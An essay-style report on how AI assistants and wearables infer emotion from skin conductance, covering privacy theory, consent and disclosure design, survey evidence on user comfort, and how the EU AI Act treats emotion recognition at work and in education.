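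Empatica, the wristband maker, also sells a seizure monitor that combines skin conductance with movement and alerts a caregiver. Convulsive seizures are much easier to detect reliably than moods because they cause rhythmic shaking and often a large rise in skin conductance. Doctors can also confirm them independently with video and EEG. Unlike the user who typed "I'm fine", the wearer usually wants someone else to know.

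For people who speak little, such as some autistic people or people with advanced dementia, a body signal may give a carer one of the few early signs of distress. A sudden rise in skin conductance could prompt the carer to check for pain, noise or heat. But the rise could just as well come from delight at a favourite song, and a wrong guess can do more harm to someone who can't easily correct the carer, so the signal works best as a reason to check on the person.

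## How does a body signal differ from telling someone how you feel?

A user who types "I'm fine" decides to answer, chooses her words and can review them before sending. She makes no such choices about the rise in her skin conductance over the same few minutes. These are very different forms of disclosure, even though an assistant may receive both and store them as information about her mood.

| | Telling someone | Body signal from a wearable |
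|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | She does, or someone asks her | The device, once she has put it on and connected it |
| Who chooses the moment? | She does, and she can delay an answer | The device's schedule, which includes moments she didn't foresee |
| Who fixes the content? | She does, though sometimes on a scale that someone else wrote | Her body produces the reading, and software gives it a meaning |
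| Can she withhold or soften it? | Yes | She can take the device off, but she can't tone down a reading |
| Does she know what she conveyed? | Mostly | Often not, unless the software shows her its conclusion |
| Can others extract new meanings later? | Yes, within what the words can support | Yes, whenever they get better software or learn what she was doing |
| Who can correct it? | She can retract or explain it | She can dispute the conclusion if she sees it, but she may have no way to disprove it |

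Some products share features of both body signals and self-reports. A skin conductance scan that the wearer starts herself is like a self-report in that she chooses when to take it. A phone prompt for a stress rating six times a day removes her choice of when to report, although she still chooses the rating. She can also take off her watch before a difficult conversation, but the gap in the record may be noticeable.

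The third row matters most. When a user says she is "fine", that may be untrue, but she and the assistant both know what the word means. A skin conductance reading has no emotional meaning until software assigns one, and the software can assign a different one later, for instance after she starts a mood log.

Developers value body signals partly because people can't control them. Emotion researchers distinguish spontaneous expressions, such as an involuntary wince, from intentional ones, such as an encouraging smile. In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), the philosopher Prégent explains that engineers prefer spontaneous expressions because they often reflect inner states more accurately. Her doctoral thesis, *Emotional privacy* (2026), traces this preference to the first face-reading systems, whose designers worried that people could "conceal their true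 feelings".

### Does permission for one cover the other?

If a user lets an assistant remember what she says about her moods, has she also agreed to let it work them out from her pulse? Here is an argument that she has not:

1. People have good reason to want control over when, how and to whom they show their feelings.
2. A voluntary self-report exercises that control.
3. Software that reads emotion from an involuntary signal bypasses it.
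4. Permission that someone gives by exercising control covers only what she was controlling.
5. So permission to use what she says about her feelings is not permission to infer them from her body.

Prégent's examples support the first premise. A parent may hide fear to calm a child, and a doctor may do the same for a patient. Someone who is still irritated may apologise sincerely because he is determined to make amends. Displaying the parent's heart rate or the apologiser's irritation could ruin the attempt, though neither person was trying to cheat anyone.

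These examples all involve other people, such as a frightened child who needs reassurance. A user doesn't have to reassure an assistant, so its record of her pulse can't undermine any reassurance. The premise is therefore weaker for a private chat than for a reading that reaches her family or employer. It still applies somewhat to the private chat, because an inferred mood can shape later replies and remain in the assistant's memory.

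The third premise faces two challenges. First, the user chose to wear the watch and connect it, so she controls whether it collects readings, though not what they contain. Second, people read each other's involuntary signals all the time, and nobody thinks noticing a blush violates privacy. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has used this kind of comparison to defend security cameras and brain-reading technology, and Prégent considers how it would apply to emotion.

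Prégent replies that the two practices differ in kind. A friend who notices a blush knows the situation, may be wrong and can change her mind when she hears an explanation. A fully functional detector would make feelings visible continuously, whatever the person did to manage them. But Prégent assumes that such a detector counts by definition as a different practice, so her reply leaves open whether today's imperfect watches do too.

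Nobody across a table can see a small rise in skin conductance at your wrist. The nearest everyday equivalent is a clammy handshake, which takes both people's participation and lasts a couple of seconds. A watch that records skin conductance all day therefore does something friends don't already do. Reading the signal needs its own permission for that reason, but this argument doesn't show that software should never read it.

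### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that information should follow the norms of its setting, can help decide what rules a body signal needs. *The danger of contextual integrity*, a critical essay, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines a flow by five parameters: the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the condition on which it moves, which she calls the transmission principle. Examples of this principle include consent, confidentiality, sale and coercion.

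The user's two words and her skin conductance readings have the same subject and recipient, but they differ in sender, type of information and terms of sharing. The words are a remark about her day that she sends herself in answer to a question. The readings are electrical measurements that her watch or phone sends under a permission she may have given months ago.

The information changes type again when software turns the readings into "stressed". Nissenbaum compares such steps to a food chain, in which analysts derive richer information from simpler data. She rejects the assumption, which companies often make, that if they hold the simpler data legitimately, they may use whatever they derive from it. If the accepted norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, working it out from a list of friends breaks the norm, even though the fact is the same.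 She also doesn't claim that the rules for the derived fact always apply to the raw data. Each flow needs its own assessment of who gains and loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether it serves the purposes of its setting.

Whether it is acceptable to read a body signal can depend heavily on the setting. A nurse may clip a pulse sensor onto a patient who insists he is fine, because the hospital is there to treat him and keeps the result confidential. In a job interview, the same sensor would help the employer and harm the candidate. Contextual integrity therefore supports separate rules for body signals, which will often, but not always, be stricter than the rules for words.

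Nissenbaum admits that the theory has trouble with raw sensor data, which she calls data primitives. In her example, an observer may recognise a mark in wet sand as a footprint, then as the footprint of someone with a limp, and finally as that of an escaped prisoner. Social norms cover things that people understand. Hardly anyone has a view on who should receive a reading of 5 microsiemens, though people are much more likely to have one on who should learn that a meeting upset them. The company already has the reading before anyone interprets it as a sign that the person was upset.

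Asking for permission at the start is not enough on its own. Nissenbaum argues that people have a real choice only if they understand what they are agreeing to. Some companies know very well what they can infer from the data, and she would put the burden on companies to prove that their inferences do no harm and meet people's expectations.

### What emotional privacy adds

Prégent thinks theories about information flows leave something out. She distinguishes actual emotional privacy, which is control over a particular piece of emotional information, from standing emotional privacy, which is the ability to exercise such control at all. In one of her examples, Daniel whispers a delicate remark to a friend in a café, and the friend repeats it aloud. Daniel has lost control of that remark, but he can still lower his voice or move to another table. On a later visit, an employee drugs his drink,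 and he cannot stop himself from revealing secrets.

A blush is like the repeated whisper, because the person can still laugh it off or explain it. A perfect emotion detector that was always on would be more like the drug. A connected watch falls somewhere between them. The wearer can't keep a surge of arousal out of the record, but she can take the watch off unless her employer requires her to wear it.

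Prégent illustrates what she thinks other theories miss with a surgeon called Marie, who is going through a bitter custody dispute and looks forward to a day of concentrating on her work. A hospital monitor announces in front of her colleagues that she is "Not emotionally ready to proceed". The hospital introduced the monitor through proper procedures and uses it to protect patients, so it might be acceptable under a theory that compares information flows with accepted norms. But Marie can no longer keep her private life out of the operating theatre or maintain the composure that her job requires.

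This criticism is only partly fair to contextual integrity. Nissenbaum's theory also requires judging accepted norms against people's interests and the purposes of the setting, which could be grounds for rejecting the monitor too. Prégent adds a specific interest to consider, which an assessor thinking only about data handling could easily overlook. She does not treat this interest as absolute. Patient safety could justify some check on surgeons, but she recommends a confidential one unless the hospital can show that only a visible alert would work.

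Her scenarios also assume a detector that makes no mistakes. If the detector were unreliable, Marie could say it was wrong, and colleagues who knew its error rate might believe her. If they trusted it anyway, she would lose control over how they saw her, possibly because of a feeling she didn't have.

### Should a system believe the person or the sensor?

A person's sincere statements about her own mind normally carry special weight, which philosophers call first-person authority. If someone says she is bored, it would be strange to ask for proof. One possible reason is that she usually knows her own feelings better than anyone else does. Another is that it is usually up to her whether to discuss them. A body sensor can weaken the first reason without affecting the second.

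Suppose three users each type "I'm fine" while their skin conductance rises. One is afraid and doesn't want to say so. Another is calm but sitting in a hot room. The third is under strain and hasn't noticed. The assistant receives the same words and a similar signal from each, so it needs one policy that treats all three acceptably.

A rough calculation shows how much weight to give the sensor when a user says "I'm fine." In Google's week-long test of Body Response, about 47% of the flagged minutes matched stress that people reported. Suppose software this precise flags 1,000 moments, 470 when users are stressed and 530 when they aren't, and that users say "I'm fine" in 30% of the stressed moments and 90% of the others. Then an alarm and an "I'm fine" occur together 141 + 477 = 618 times, and the user is stressed in 141 of those, or 23%.

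The 30% and 90% are guesses. But even if stressed users always said they were fine, the share would be 470 / (470 + 477), or about half. Under these assumptions, the software would be right no more than half the time when it contradicted the user. Google's lenient scoring probably makes the sensor look better than it is.

Signals and self-reports match best when arousal is high. In *Electrodermal activity*, Meijer, Arts and colleagues (2023) compared the number of skin conductance responses in a moving 20-second window with people's ratings of their own arousal, which they gave continuously with a hand controller while watching videos. For highly arousing videos, the median correlation was 0.44 in one dataset and 0.69 in another. For calmer videos, it was 0.02 and −0.55. It was also 0.02 in a third dataset, in which 26 people took part in debates and rated themselves afterwards while watching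 recordings.

The 0.69 and the −0.55 come from one-minute videos, each with only three separate 20-second windows, so neither is very reliable. Still, none of the results gives software much reason to overrule someone who says they feel calm.

A user may say she is fine to hide her fear. The sensor accurately detects her arousal, and a guess that she isn't fine would be correct. But she knows she is afraid and has decided not to talk about it, so the assistant should respond to the message she chose to send. Even a gentle "Are you sure?" would reveal that it had used the reading to check her answer. A threat to someone's safety could outweigh her wish for discretion. Skin conductance alone can't establish such a threat, though something she had written might.

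When the user in the hot room says "I'm fine," she is right about her feelings. The sensor also measures her sweat correctly, but the system draws the wrong conclusion about her feelings from it. A room thermometer might prevent this mistake. The worst response would be to treat her answer as further evidence that she is hiding something, because then nothing she could say would correct the mistake.

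First-person authority is weakest when a wearable detects signs of stress that the user hasn't noticed. She is the best judge of how she feels, but she has no special knowledge of her pulse or sweat glands. If she says she isn't stressed, whether she is wrong depends on what "stressed" means. "Your heart rate has been above its usual level for two hours" and "I'm fine" can both be true.

Telling her more than that carries some risk. Meijer and colleagues describe the two-factor theory of emotion, which holds that the same bodily state can lead to different feelings depending on how the person interprets it. If that theory is right, a notification that says "You are stressed" might help produce the feeling it reports.

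This user also couldn't have told anyone about her state, because she didn't know about it. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that a scholar named Bouchagiar has proposed a human right to "opacity", which would bar governments from reading people's unconscious and pre-conscious emotional states. His concern is state surveillance, but a company could respect the same interest by showing such readings only to the wearer.

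An assistant can suit all three users by accepting what they say about their feelings, describing body readings only as measurements, and mentioning those readings only if the user has asked it to. The user who hides her fear can keep it private, and the one in the hot room isn't mislabeled. The third can still learn about her raised heart rate if she wants to. However, the assistant will sometimes fail to offer comfort to someone who would have welcomed it.

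### Objections

Self-reports are not always voluntary. An employer can require a daily mood form, and an anxious partner can insist on an answer. Because such reports may not be an exercise of control, the second premise above covers only voluntary ones. Their existence doesn't support reading body signals without separate permission. A worker who has to fill in the form can still write "fine" and keep her real mood to herself, but she loses much of that protection if she has to wear a wristband.

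Written words can also reveal more than their author intended. A curt reply at two in the morning may suggest distress, and the chatbot tested by Quan and colleagues estimated people's emotions from their accounts of ordinary events. So the important difference is between what a person states and what software infers, whether from body signals or text. Someone who writes a message has more control because she can reread it and change the tone. But an assistant that recorded "seems depressed" from her punctuation would also need a justification beyond her having sent it a message.

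By itself, an arousal score is usually less intimate than a diary. A diary can contain names, motives and regrets, while a score doesn't even distinguish fear from delight. In another of Prégent's scenarios, a man named Alfred wears glasses and a watch that monitor his emotions to help him manage stress. At a dinner with friends, the system detects signs of sexual desire whenever a friend's spouse speaks, and two other guests see his phone display "arousal spike (87%)".

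The number doesn't include a cause, but the guests can look around the table for one. An AI assistant may be able to do the same with a calendar and messages. The objection therefore holds for a score that only the wearer sees, but it is much weaker once someone else can combine the score with context. Prégent suggests replacing Alfred's notifications with private charts that he opens when he wants to.

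The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that the argument from control depends on people being able to report their feelings, which some can't easily do. Prégent herself accepts that emotion recognition could be desirable in residential dementia care. Some residents can no longer reliably express pain or fear, so a sensor doesn't bypass a report they could have given themselves.

That justifies only a limited exception for their care. A resident who can't describe her pain also can't object if the home passes her readings to an insurer. She may still push a hand away or calm down when someone sits with her, and staff should give those responses more weight than the score.

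## What would valid consent and honest disclosure require?

Privacy rules and research ethics usually require consent to be informed, specific, freely given and revocable. When an assistant asks about someone's day and she types "I'm fine", the exchange comes close to meeting all four conditions. She understands the question, answers only that question, could have ignored it, and can delete her answer. All four conditions are harder to meet with a wristband that records skin conductance all day.

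### Four decisions behind one button

A company that wants an assistant to respond to its users' skin conductance needs permission for four things, even if its app has only one "Allow" button.

| Permission | What the user agrees to | Why she might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The wristband records her skin conductance and stores it | She doesn't want a record of her body at all hours |
| Inference | Software estimates her arousal from the readings | She wears the band to detect seizures and wants nothing else from it |
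| Action | The assistant changes what it says or does because of the estimate | She wants a private chart, not an assistant that turns gentle when she sweats |
| Sharing | Someone else receives the readings or the estimate | She would show them to her doctor but not to her manager |

A company needs body readings to infer emotion and needs that inference to act on it, but it can share data at any stage. If a user refuses inference but lets the company share her raw readings, the recipient can run its own emotion software on them, so her refusal protects her only if it also binds the recipient.

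The assistant's actions also differ too much for one permission to cover them all. Someone who is happy for the assistant to suggest a breathing exercise may be appalled if it messages her sister. Training a model on her readings also requires separate consent, because the training helps the company draw conclusions about other people. The Muse headband's customers had no chance to give or refuse that consent.

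### Do wearers know what a sensor can reveal?

People can understand the question "How do you feel?" without knowing any physiology. A mood log can still mislead them about its use, since few would guess that their entries help software interpret old recordings. To understand what skin conductance data can reveal, they also have to know that sweating varies with arousal and that software can use this connection.

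Schneegass, Poguntke and Machulla (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Information Representation on Willingness to Share Information*, tested whether people connect sensor data with what software can derive from it. They asked 248 people to imagine setting up a new wearable with an app that requested permission to share their data. Some questions named a sensor, and others named something derived from its data. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to share was 3.01 for skin temperature but 3.81 for training intensity, which software can estimate from temperature. It was 3.22 for heart rate data and 2.70 for life expectancy.

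The heart rate result makes little sense as a way to protect privacy, because anyone who has the heart rate data can use it to estimate life expectancy and learn other things. People seem to have reacted to how flattering each item sounded. Skin conductance and stress both averaged 2.95, but that doesn't show that people knew the two were related.

Schneegass and colleagues recommend that apps name the derived information they request. This would help, but their results suggest how a company could abuse it. An app could request skin conductance to measure "workout recovery" and get consent from people who would have refused a request to measure "stress". The request should therefore name the most sensitive inference the company plans to make, even if it also plans more appealing ones.

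Experience with a device doesn't ensure that users understand what happens to their data. Velykoivanenko, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues (2021), in *Are Those Steps Worth Your Privacy?*, gave 227 university students Fitbits for four months and then surveyed them. Only 20.8% could correctly draw how their data moved between the tracker, the phone and Fitbit's servers. A large majority thought software could infer drug use or sexual activity from the data with at least moderate precision, but almost nobody thought the same of religion or political views. The survey did not ask about emotion. In a follow-up interview, one student said certain facts could be inferred accurately "because they can be entered in the app", which confuses an inference with a self-report.

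Thirteen of the students said they had taken the tracker off during the day for privacy. Twelve of them mentioned showering, and none mentioned a private conversation, although that is when an emotion reading might reveal the most.

Gabriele and Chiasson (2020) surveyed 212 tracker users in *Understanding fitness tracker users’ security and privacy knowledge, attitudes and behaviours*. The users were confident about what their devices collected but unsure how companies used it. According to Velykoivanenko and colleagues, 61% of those users thought an employer could reject a job applicant over poor mental health inferred from sleep data, but only 21% thought it likely. So a general warning that "data may reveal health information" may repeat what many users already think possible without changing whether they think it applies to them.

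### Does the purpose matter?

Consent is specific when it covers a stated use. The purpose of a mood question is usually obvious, but a skin conductance recording could have dozens of uses, including some nobody has thought of yet.

In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi measured how much people's comfort with emotion inference depends on its purpose. They surveyed 300 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and race, and another 385 who were people of colour, had current or past mental illness, or were trans or non-binary. Each person rated 56 scenarios from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). The scenarios combined two settings (an employer or a healthcare provider), two kinds of input (facial images, or speech and text) and 14 purposes.

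Average comfort was about 32.5 at work and 50 in healthcare, and was nearly the same in both samples. The next table shows how some of the purposes affected comfort in the first sample, in points above or below a baseline purpose. The baseline was to give the employer or provider "data-driven insights" into people's wellbeing.

| Purpose of inferring emotion | At work | In healthcare |
|---|---|---|
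| Detecting a risk of harm to others | +6.4 | −0.3 |
| Estimating the mental health of a group | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| Estimating an individual's mental health | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Diagnosing neurological disorders earlier | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| Developing a chatbot that gives therapy | +1.7 | −7.9 |

Effects smaller than about two points could be due to chance. Workers were more comfortable with an estimate for the whole group than with one for each person, which suggests that an employer could reduce discomfort by giving up individual results. Of the 14 purposes, patients liked the therapy chatbot least. But the survey ran from October 2021 to February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and people may now picture such a chatbot quite differently.

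Roemmich and Andalibi conclude that contextual integrity should include purpose as a sixth parameter, alongside Nissenbaum's five. Their results support at least the practical point that a consent request that leaves out the purpose omits something people care about. The purposes differed by about ten points in each setting, though, less than the 17-point gap between work and healthcare.

Individual differences were larger still, accounting for about 70% of the variation in ratings. Comfort at work rose by 0.54 points for each point of trust in the employer on a 100-point scale, so two people whose trust differed by 50 points would differ by about 27 points in comfort. The average of 50 in healthcare includes many patients who are comfortable and many who aren't, and a company can find out which are which only by asking them.

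Roemmich and Andalibi also suggest that baseline comfort is lower in healthcare than at work, because their statistical model has intercepts of 28.9 for healthcare and 36.6 for work. Those values describe someone with no trust in the provider or employer and a score of zero on privacy concern. The plain averages are a better guide for ordinary people, and they show greater comfort in healthcare.

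### How far can a hypothetical scenario be trusted?

For each scenario, people were asked to assume that they had already consented and that the employer or provider would keep the information confidential and store it for as long as the law allowed. The low ratings at work are striking given the assumed consent and confidentiality, though the storage period may have lowered them. Many of the purposes also included a benefit, such as safety or support, which probably raised comfort.

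None of the study's scenarios involved a body sensor. People were slightly more comfortable with speech and text than with facial images, so the type of input matters, but the study doesn't show how comfortable they would be with a wristband. They might find it less intrusive than a camera because it doesn't take pictures, or worse because they can't control their sweat glands as they can their faces.

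Rating a scenario also differs from making a decision. Participants were not being offered an attractive watch, had no manager waiting for an answer and had no experience of the assistant's advice. Roemmich and Andalibi discuss the "privacy paradox", in which people who say they care about privacy often act as if they don't. One explanation is that they don't care very much. Another is that they don't know what companies do with their data, and this explanation fits the awareness studies better. In either case, the survey is a more reliable guide to which uses make people uneasy than to who would press "Allow".

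### Can she say no?

A person consents freely only if refusing does her little harm. If an assistant asks an unwelcome question about her mood, she can ignore it or type "fine". She can refuse a wristband just as easily, unless her employer expects her to wear one or her insurer charges her more if she doesn't.

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers for *Emotion AI at Work*. The workers saw emotion inference by employers as a deep violation of privacy, and the interviews suggested that it could also enforce emotional labour, the effort of showing the feelings a job demands, such as a receptionist's cheerfulness. Fifteen interviews can't establish how common these views are, but they help explain the average of 32.5 in the larger survey, where most people were uncomfortable even though the scenario included consent.

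A simple way to test consent in a consumer assistant is to refuse and see what stops working. A user who declines to share skin conductance should lose only the features that need it, such as stress alerts. An assistant that stopped helping her with email until she connected her wristband would be penalizing her for refusing.

An employer can't make consent valid just by adding a "No" button, because workers may worry about who sees that they pressed it. It would also have to make sure that managers could not find out who had taken part, and some workers would still doubt it.

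### What deleting a recording leaves behind

Deleting an entry from a simple mood log fully removes it, but a skin conductance recording may already have changed the software by the time the user deletes it.

Suppose an assistant has calibrated itself to her with three months of readings and mood entries. It has learned that her conductance averages 4 µS with a standard deviation of 1 µS, and that her stress score is s = −1 + 1.2z, where z is the number of standard deviations above her average. She then deletes all her recordings and entries, but keeps wearing the band for her exercise log. The next day it reads 6 µS, so z = 2 and s = 1.4. The formula that converts scores to probabilities gives:

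1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)) ≈ 0.80

The software reports an 80% chance that the wearer is stressed. To calculate this, it needed only four stored numbers: her average, her standard deviation, the weight of 1.2 and the constant of −1. None of these is a recording, so a company could keep all four and still truthfully say that it had deleted her recordings.

Her data may also have helped train a model that the company uses for everyone. Deleting her file doesn't change that model, and retraining it without her data could be expensive. With thousands of contributors, though, her influence on the model is probably small, and the model may contain little that is specific to her. The personal calibration is more urgent because it exists only to interpret her body's signals, and a company can delete it at almost no cost.

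After a user disconnects her watch, written conclusions can remain in chat histories and memories, as they can in ChatGPT. Anyone who has already received a copy may keep it. A company can't delete every copy, so before she agrees, it should tell her which records she can later have deleted. If she withdraws consent, it should delete the calibration and any stored estimates along with the recordings, unless she asks to keep them.

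### The research form and the permission screen

Researchers who study emotion with wearables have had to consider these problems in more detail than most app developers. *Ethical Considerations and Checklist for Affective Research With Wearables* (Behnke, Saganowski and colleagues, 2024) adapts a digital health checklist for this work. The checklist covers participants' experience, including the possibility that taking part will itself cause negative emotions, as well as privacy, data management, and access and usability. Three of the paper's four authors also ran the smartwatch study that failed to detect intense emotion in new people.

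A typical health permission screen on a phone lists kinds of data, such as heart rate and sleep, with a switch beside each, so the user has fairly precise control over which data an app can read. The screen doesn't cover what the app may infer from the data, or what happens if a stress score upsets her. To learn how long the app will keep the data, she usually has to look in a privacy policy. An app's permission can also last for years after she has forgotten it, whereas a research study has an end date and usually a named researcher to contact.

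Research practice doesn't always follow the checklist. In the student stress study by Brown and colleagues, participants consented by ticking a required checkbox at the start of a survey form. A careful explanation can come before a checkbox, but ticking the box doesn't show that the participant understood the explanation.

Lee, Kang and Lee, in *Understanding Privacy Risks and Perceived Benefits in Open Dataset Collection*, followed 100 people who contributed four weeks of phone and wearable data to an open dataset for emotion research. As Roemmich and Andalibi summarise the results, participants generally didn't consider the sensor data very sensitive, because they found it hard to see how software could infer their emotions from it, though they did worry that it would reveal their personal traits. If people who have joined an emotion study struggle to see how sensor data can reveal emotion,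 a phone screen that reads "heart rate: on" is unlikely to convey it.

### Two sample notices

Smartwatch users want to know exactly what a device collects, who will see it and what they will do with it, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. An assistant that reads skin conductance should also disclose that it infers arousal, which signals it uses, how often it is wrong and how long it keeps the results. "Arousal" may confuse or embarrass people who don't know its psychological meaning, so a notice could describe it as how activated the body is.

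Error rates are the easiest part of a disclosure to present misleadingly. For example, Google could truthfully have quoted 85% accuracy for Body Response, which would have made it sound far better than it is. Users need to know how many alerts are wrong and how much stress the software misses. When Universiteit Leiden (2025) publicised the Dutch student study, it warned that consumer smartwatches may measure stress and tiredness less accurately than promised, but a company that sells the watches has less reason to volunteer this.

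Here is a notice for a mood log:

> **Your mood log**
> We save the mood you enter and the time you enter it, and use them to draw your weekly chart. We don't combine them with data from your watch or use them to train AI. Only you can see them. You can skip any question. We delete entries after 12 months, or as soon as you ask.

And here is one for an assistant that reads electrodermal activity (EDA):

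> **Skin conductance and your assistant**
> Your wristband measures small changes in sweat all day, including when you aren't using the assistant. If you agree, we use them to estimate how activated your body is. We can't tell whether you feel good or bad. Heat, exercise, coffee and some medicines can cause the same readings.
>
> We are often wrong. In a one-week test, about half of the minutes we flagged were not stressful, and we missed about half of the stressful ones.
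>
> We use the estimate only to offer you breathing exercises. We don't share it or use it to train AI. We delete readings after 7 days and estimates after 30. We also keep a personal baseline, which we delete when you turn this off.
>
> These settings are off until you choose:
> - Record my skin conductance
> - Estimate how activated I am
> - Let the assistant offer exercises based on the estimate

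The error rates in the second notice come from Google's test, and a real company would need to test its own product on people like its customers. There is no switch for sharing because this imaginary company doesn't share the data, and it would have to ask users again before it started.

The mood log's notice can be short partly because the company promises not to combine the entries with watch data. Without that promise, the company would have to explain that each entry could help software interpret the wearer's body signals, and the notice would be much more like the one for the watch.

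### Should the assistant show her its estimate?

Users can't correct estimates they never see, which is a strong reason to let them see whatever a system has stored about their feelings.

Seeing a device's estimate of their emotions may change what people feel. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed men photographs of semi-nude women while playing fake heartbeats that he told them were their own. The men preferred the photographs during which the heartbeat sped up or slowed down. This shows that people can use false information about their bodies to decide how they feel. However, the experiment tested attraction to photographs, so it doesn't prove that a false stress alert at work makes people stressed.

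This would also corrupt the records that software learns from. If a watch with the precision found in Google's test sends 1,000 alerts, 470 will come when the wearer is stressed and 530 when she isn't. Suppose the watch asks for her mood after each alert. If she would have logged "stressed" for all 470 anyway, and the alert persuades her to log it for a fifth of the other 530, she will log "stressed" after 470 + 106 = 576 alerts. The software's precision will appear to have risen from 47% to about 58% even though neither the sensor nor the model has improved, and a model trained on those entries would learn to repeat its mistakes.

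Asking for her mood before revealing the reading would avoid much of this. But a prompt that arrives only when the sensor has detected something would still be a hint, so the app should also send prompts at random times.

Some people may get little from the estimate. *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (2021), an interview study of 17 people in China who used automatic stress tracking, identifies three challenges in engaging with the data. If a score comes with no explanation, the wearer has to work out what caused it and what to do about it.

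The best compromise is probably a page of estimates that the user can open whenever she likes, with each measurement shown first and its interpretation marked as a guess. She could delete or dispute any entry. The assistant would not tell her its estimate of her mood unless she had asked for alerts. Someone prone to health anxiety could leave the page closed, and someone who wanted to check the assistant's assumptions would know where to look.

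### Consent fatigue

People who face too many prompts stop reading them and press whatever dismisses them, so asking more often can make consent less real. A Garmin watch that computes a stress score every three minutes produces 480 a day, and nobody could approve each one. Even renewing four permissions for each of five apps once a month would mean 240 decisions a year.

This objection rules out asking before every reading. It is much weaker against asking a few separate questions at the start, and asking again when the company wants to make a new inference, take a new kind of action or send the data to someone new. Those changes should be rare. If a company changes its plans so often that the prompts become a nuisance, users have good reason to be wary of it.

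A request for consent can also be easier to answer if it comes when the data is needed. If a user asks why she felt so tense last week, the assistant can offer to look at her skin conductance for that week only. She then knows what the data is for, because she has just asked the question it might help answer.

Defaults matter most for people who never answer. Only 22% of the students in the Fitbit study had changed their privacy settings, and most of those interviewed hadn't known that such options existed. If a company turns inference on by default and puts the switch in a menu, most people will probably leave it on, whatever they would have chosen. The company should leave inference off until the user turns it on, and let the permission lapse after a few months without use. This protects users who have forgotten about the setting, without another prompt, and those who miss the breathing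 exercises can turn inference back on.

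## How does the law treat signals, inferences and self-reports?

Whether a company has to ask for these permissions depends on where its users live and how the law there classifies their data. Suppose the company behind an assistant holds three records about one user from the same evening: the raw electrodermal activity (EDA) trace from her wristband, the label "stressed" that software computed from the trace, and a message in which she typed "I feel stressed". All three may concern the same feeling, but many laws treat them differently, and at least one covers none of them.

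### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, mostly according to their purpose, so a raw EDA trace in a database doesn't trigger its rules on emotion. Those rules apply to emotion recognition systems, which the Act defines as AI systems for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. It defines biometric data as personal data resulting from "specific technical processing" relating to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

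The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list heartbeats, electrocardiograms and brain recordings as possible sources of biometric data. They don't mention skin conductance (EDA), but sweating is also physiological, so software that infers stress from EDA almost certainly uses biometric data too.

Under the same guidelines, software that infers emotion from keystrokes (the way someone types) uses biometric data, but software that infers it from the content of a text does not. The rules on emotion recognition therefore don't cover an assistant that reads "I feel stressed" and concludes that the user is stressed, though they would cover one that reached that conclusion from the rhythm of her typing.

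The preamble makes the Act's definition of biometric data less certain. According to the European Commission's *Recital 14* page, the term "should be interpreted in light of" the definition in EU data protection law, which covers only data that can uniquely identify someone. If a court applied that condition to the Act, pulse data might qualify as biometric and EDA might not, since pulse data identifies people better.

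The European Commission rejects this narrow reading. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the Act leaves out the words about unique identification because it also covers systems that use biometric data for other purposes. The recital supports this, since it adds that biometric data can allow software to recognise emotions. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

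### Is stress an emotion?

The preamble lists happiness, sadness, anger, excitement, shame and several other emotions, and the European Commission wants authorities to read the list broadly. Physical states such as pain or fatigue don't count, so a system that warns a tired lorry driver to take a break is not emotion recognition, and neither is one that detects illness. A seizure alarm that uses skin conductance should fall outside the definition for the same reason.

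Neither list includes stress, but one example in the February 2025 guidelines suggests that it counts as an emotion. The guidelines state that the health and safety exceptions to the ban on inferring emotions do not permit general monitoring of workers' stress levels. Such monitoring would need an exception only if the ban covered inferring stress. Another example is less clear, because it forbids employers from measuring "anxiety based on measured stress levels", which treats anxiety as the emotion and stress as a reading from which software derives it.

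Arousal is harder to classify. The guidelines allow a school to track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but not to detect "emotional arousal and anxiousness". A company could reply that its score measures only how active the sympathetic nervous system is. Coffee and hot rooms also raise that activity, so the score would describe a physical state, much as a fatigue score does. This describes what EDA measures more accurately than calling the score "stress".

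An authority would probably look at how the product uses the score. The guidelines warn companies not to avoid the rules by calling an emotion an "attitude", and the same reasoning could apply to an "activation score" that triggers a message about calming down. An app that displays "your heart rate is above its usual level" is reporting a measurement, while one that displays "you seem stressed" is inferring an emotion. A company could exploit the grey area between the two by selling managers an arousal score and letting them infer the emotion themselves.

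These rules define a system by its purpose, not its accuracy, so a watchmaker couldn't avoid the Act by showing that its stress alerts are unreliable. The preamble even gives the limited reliability of emotion recognition as a reason for regulating it.

### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met, which limits it to very specific uses. Within those limits, the European Commission interprets the ban broadly. A workplace can be a warehouse, a car or a video call, and the ban protects trainees, contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees.

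The ban has no exception for consent, so an employer that gives staff wristbands to track their stress breaks it even if every worker agrees. Reporting only a team's average doesn't seem to help either, although the workers surveyed by Roemmich and Andalibi were more comfortable with group results. One of the Commission's examples of a prohibited use is an AI system that tracks the emotional tone of video meetings to improve how a team works together. The software would have to infer individual people's emotions before it could average them.

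The exceptions are narrow:

- **Medical reasons.** Therapeutic use means the use of a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements. General wellbeing doesn't qualify, and the Commission would not allow a system that looks for burnout or depression among staff.
- **Safety reasons.** The danger must be to life or health, so an employer can't rely on this exception to prevent theft. Monitoring may be acceptable if a worker's stress poses a specific danger, for instance while operating dangerous machinery.

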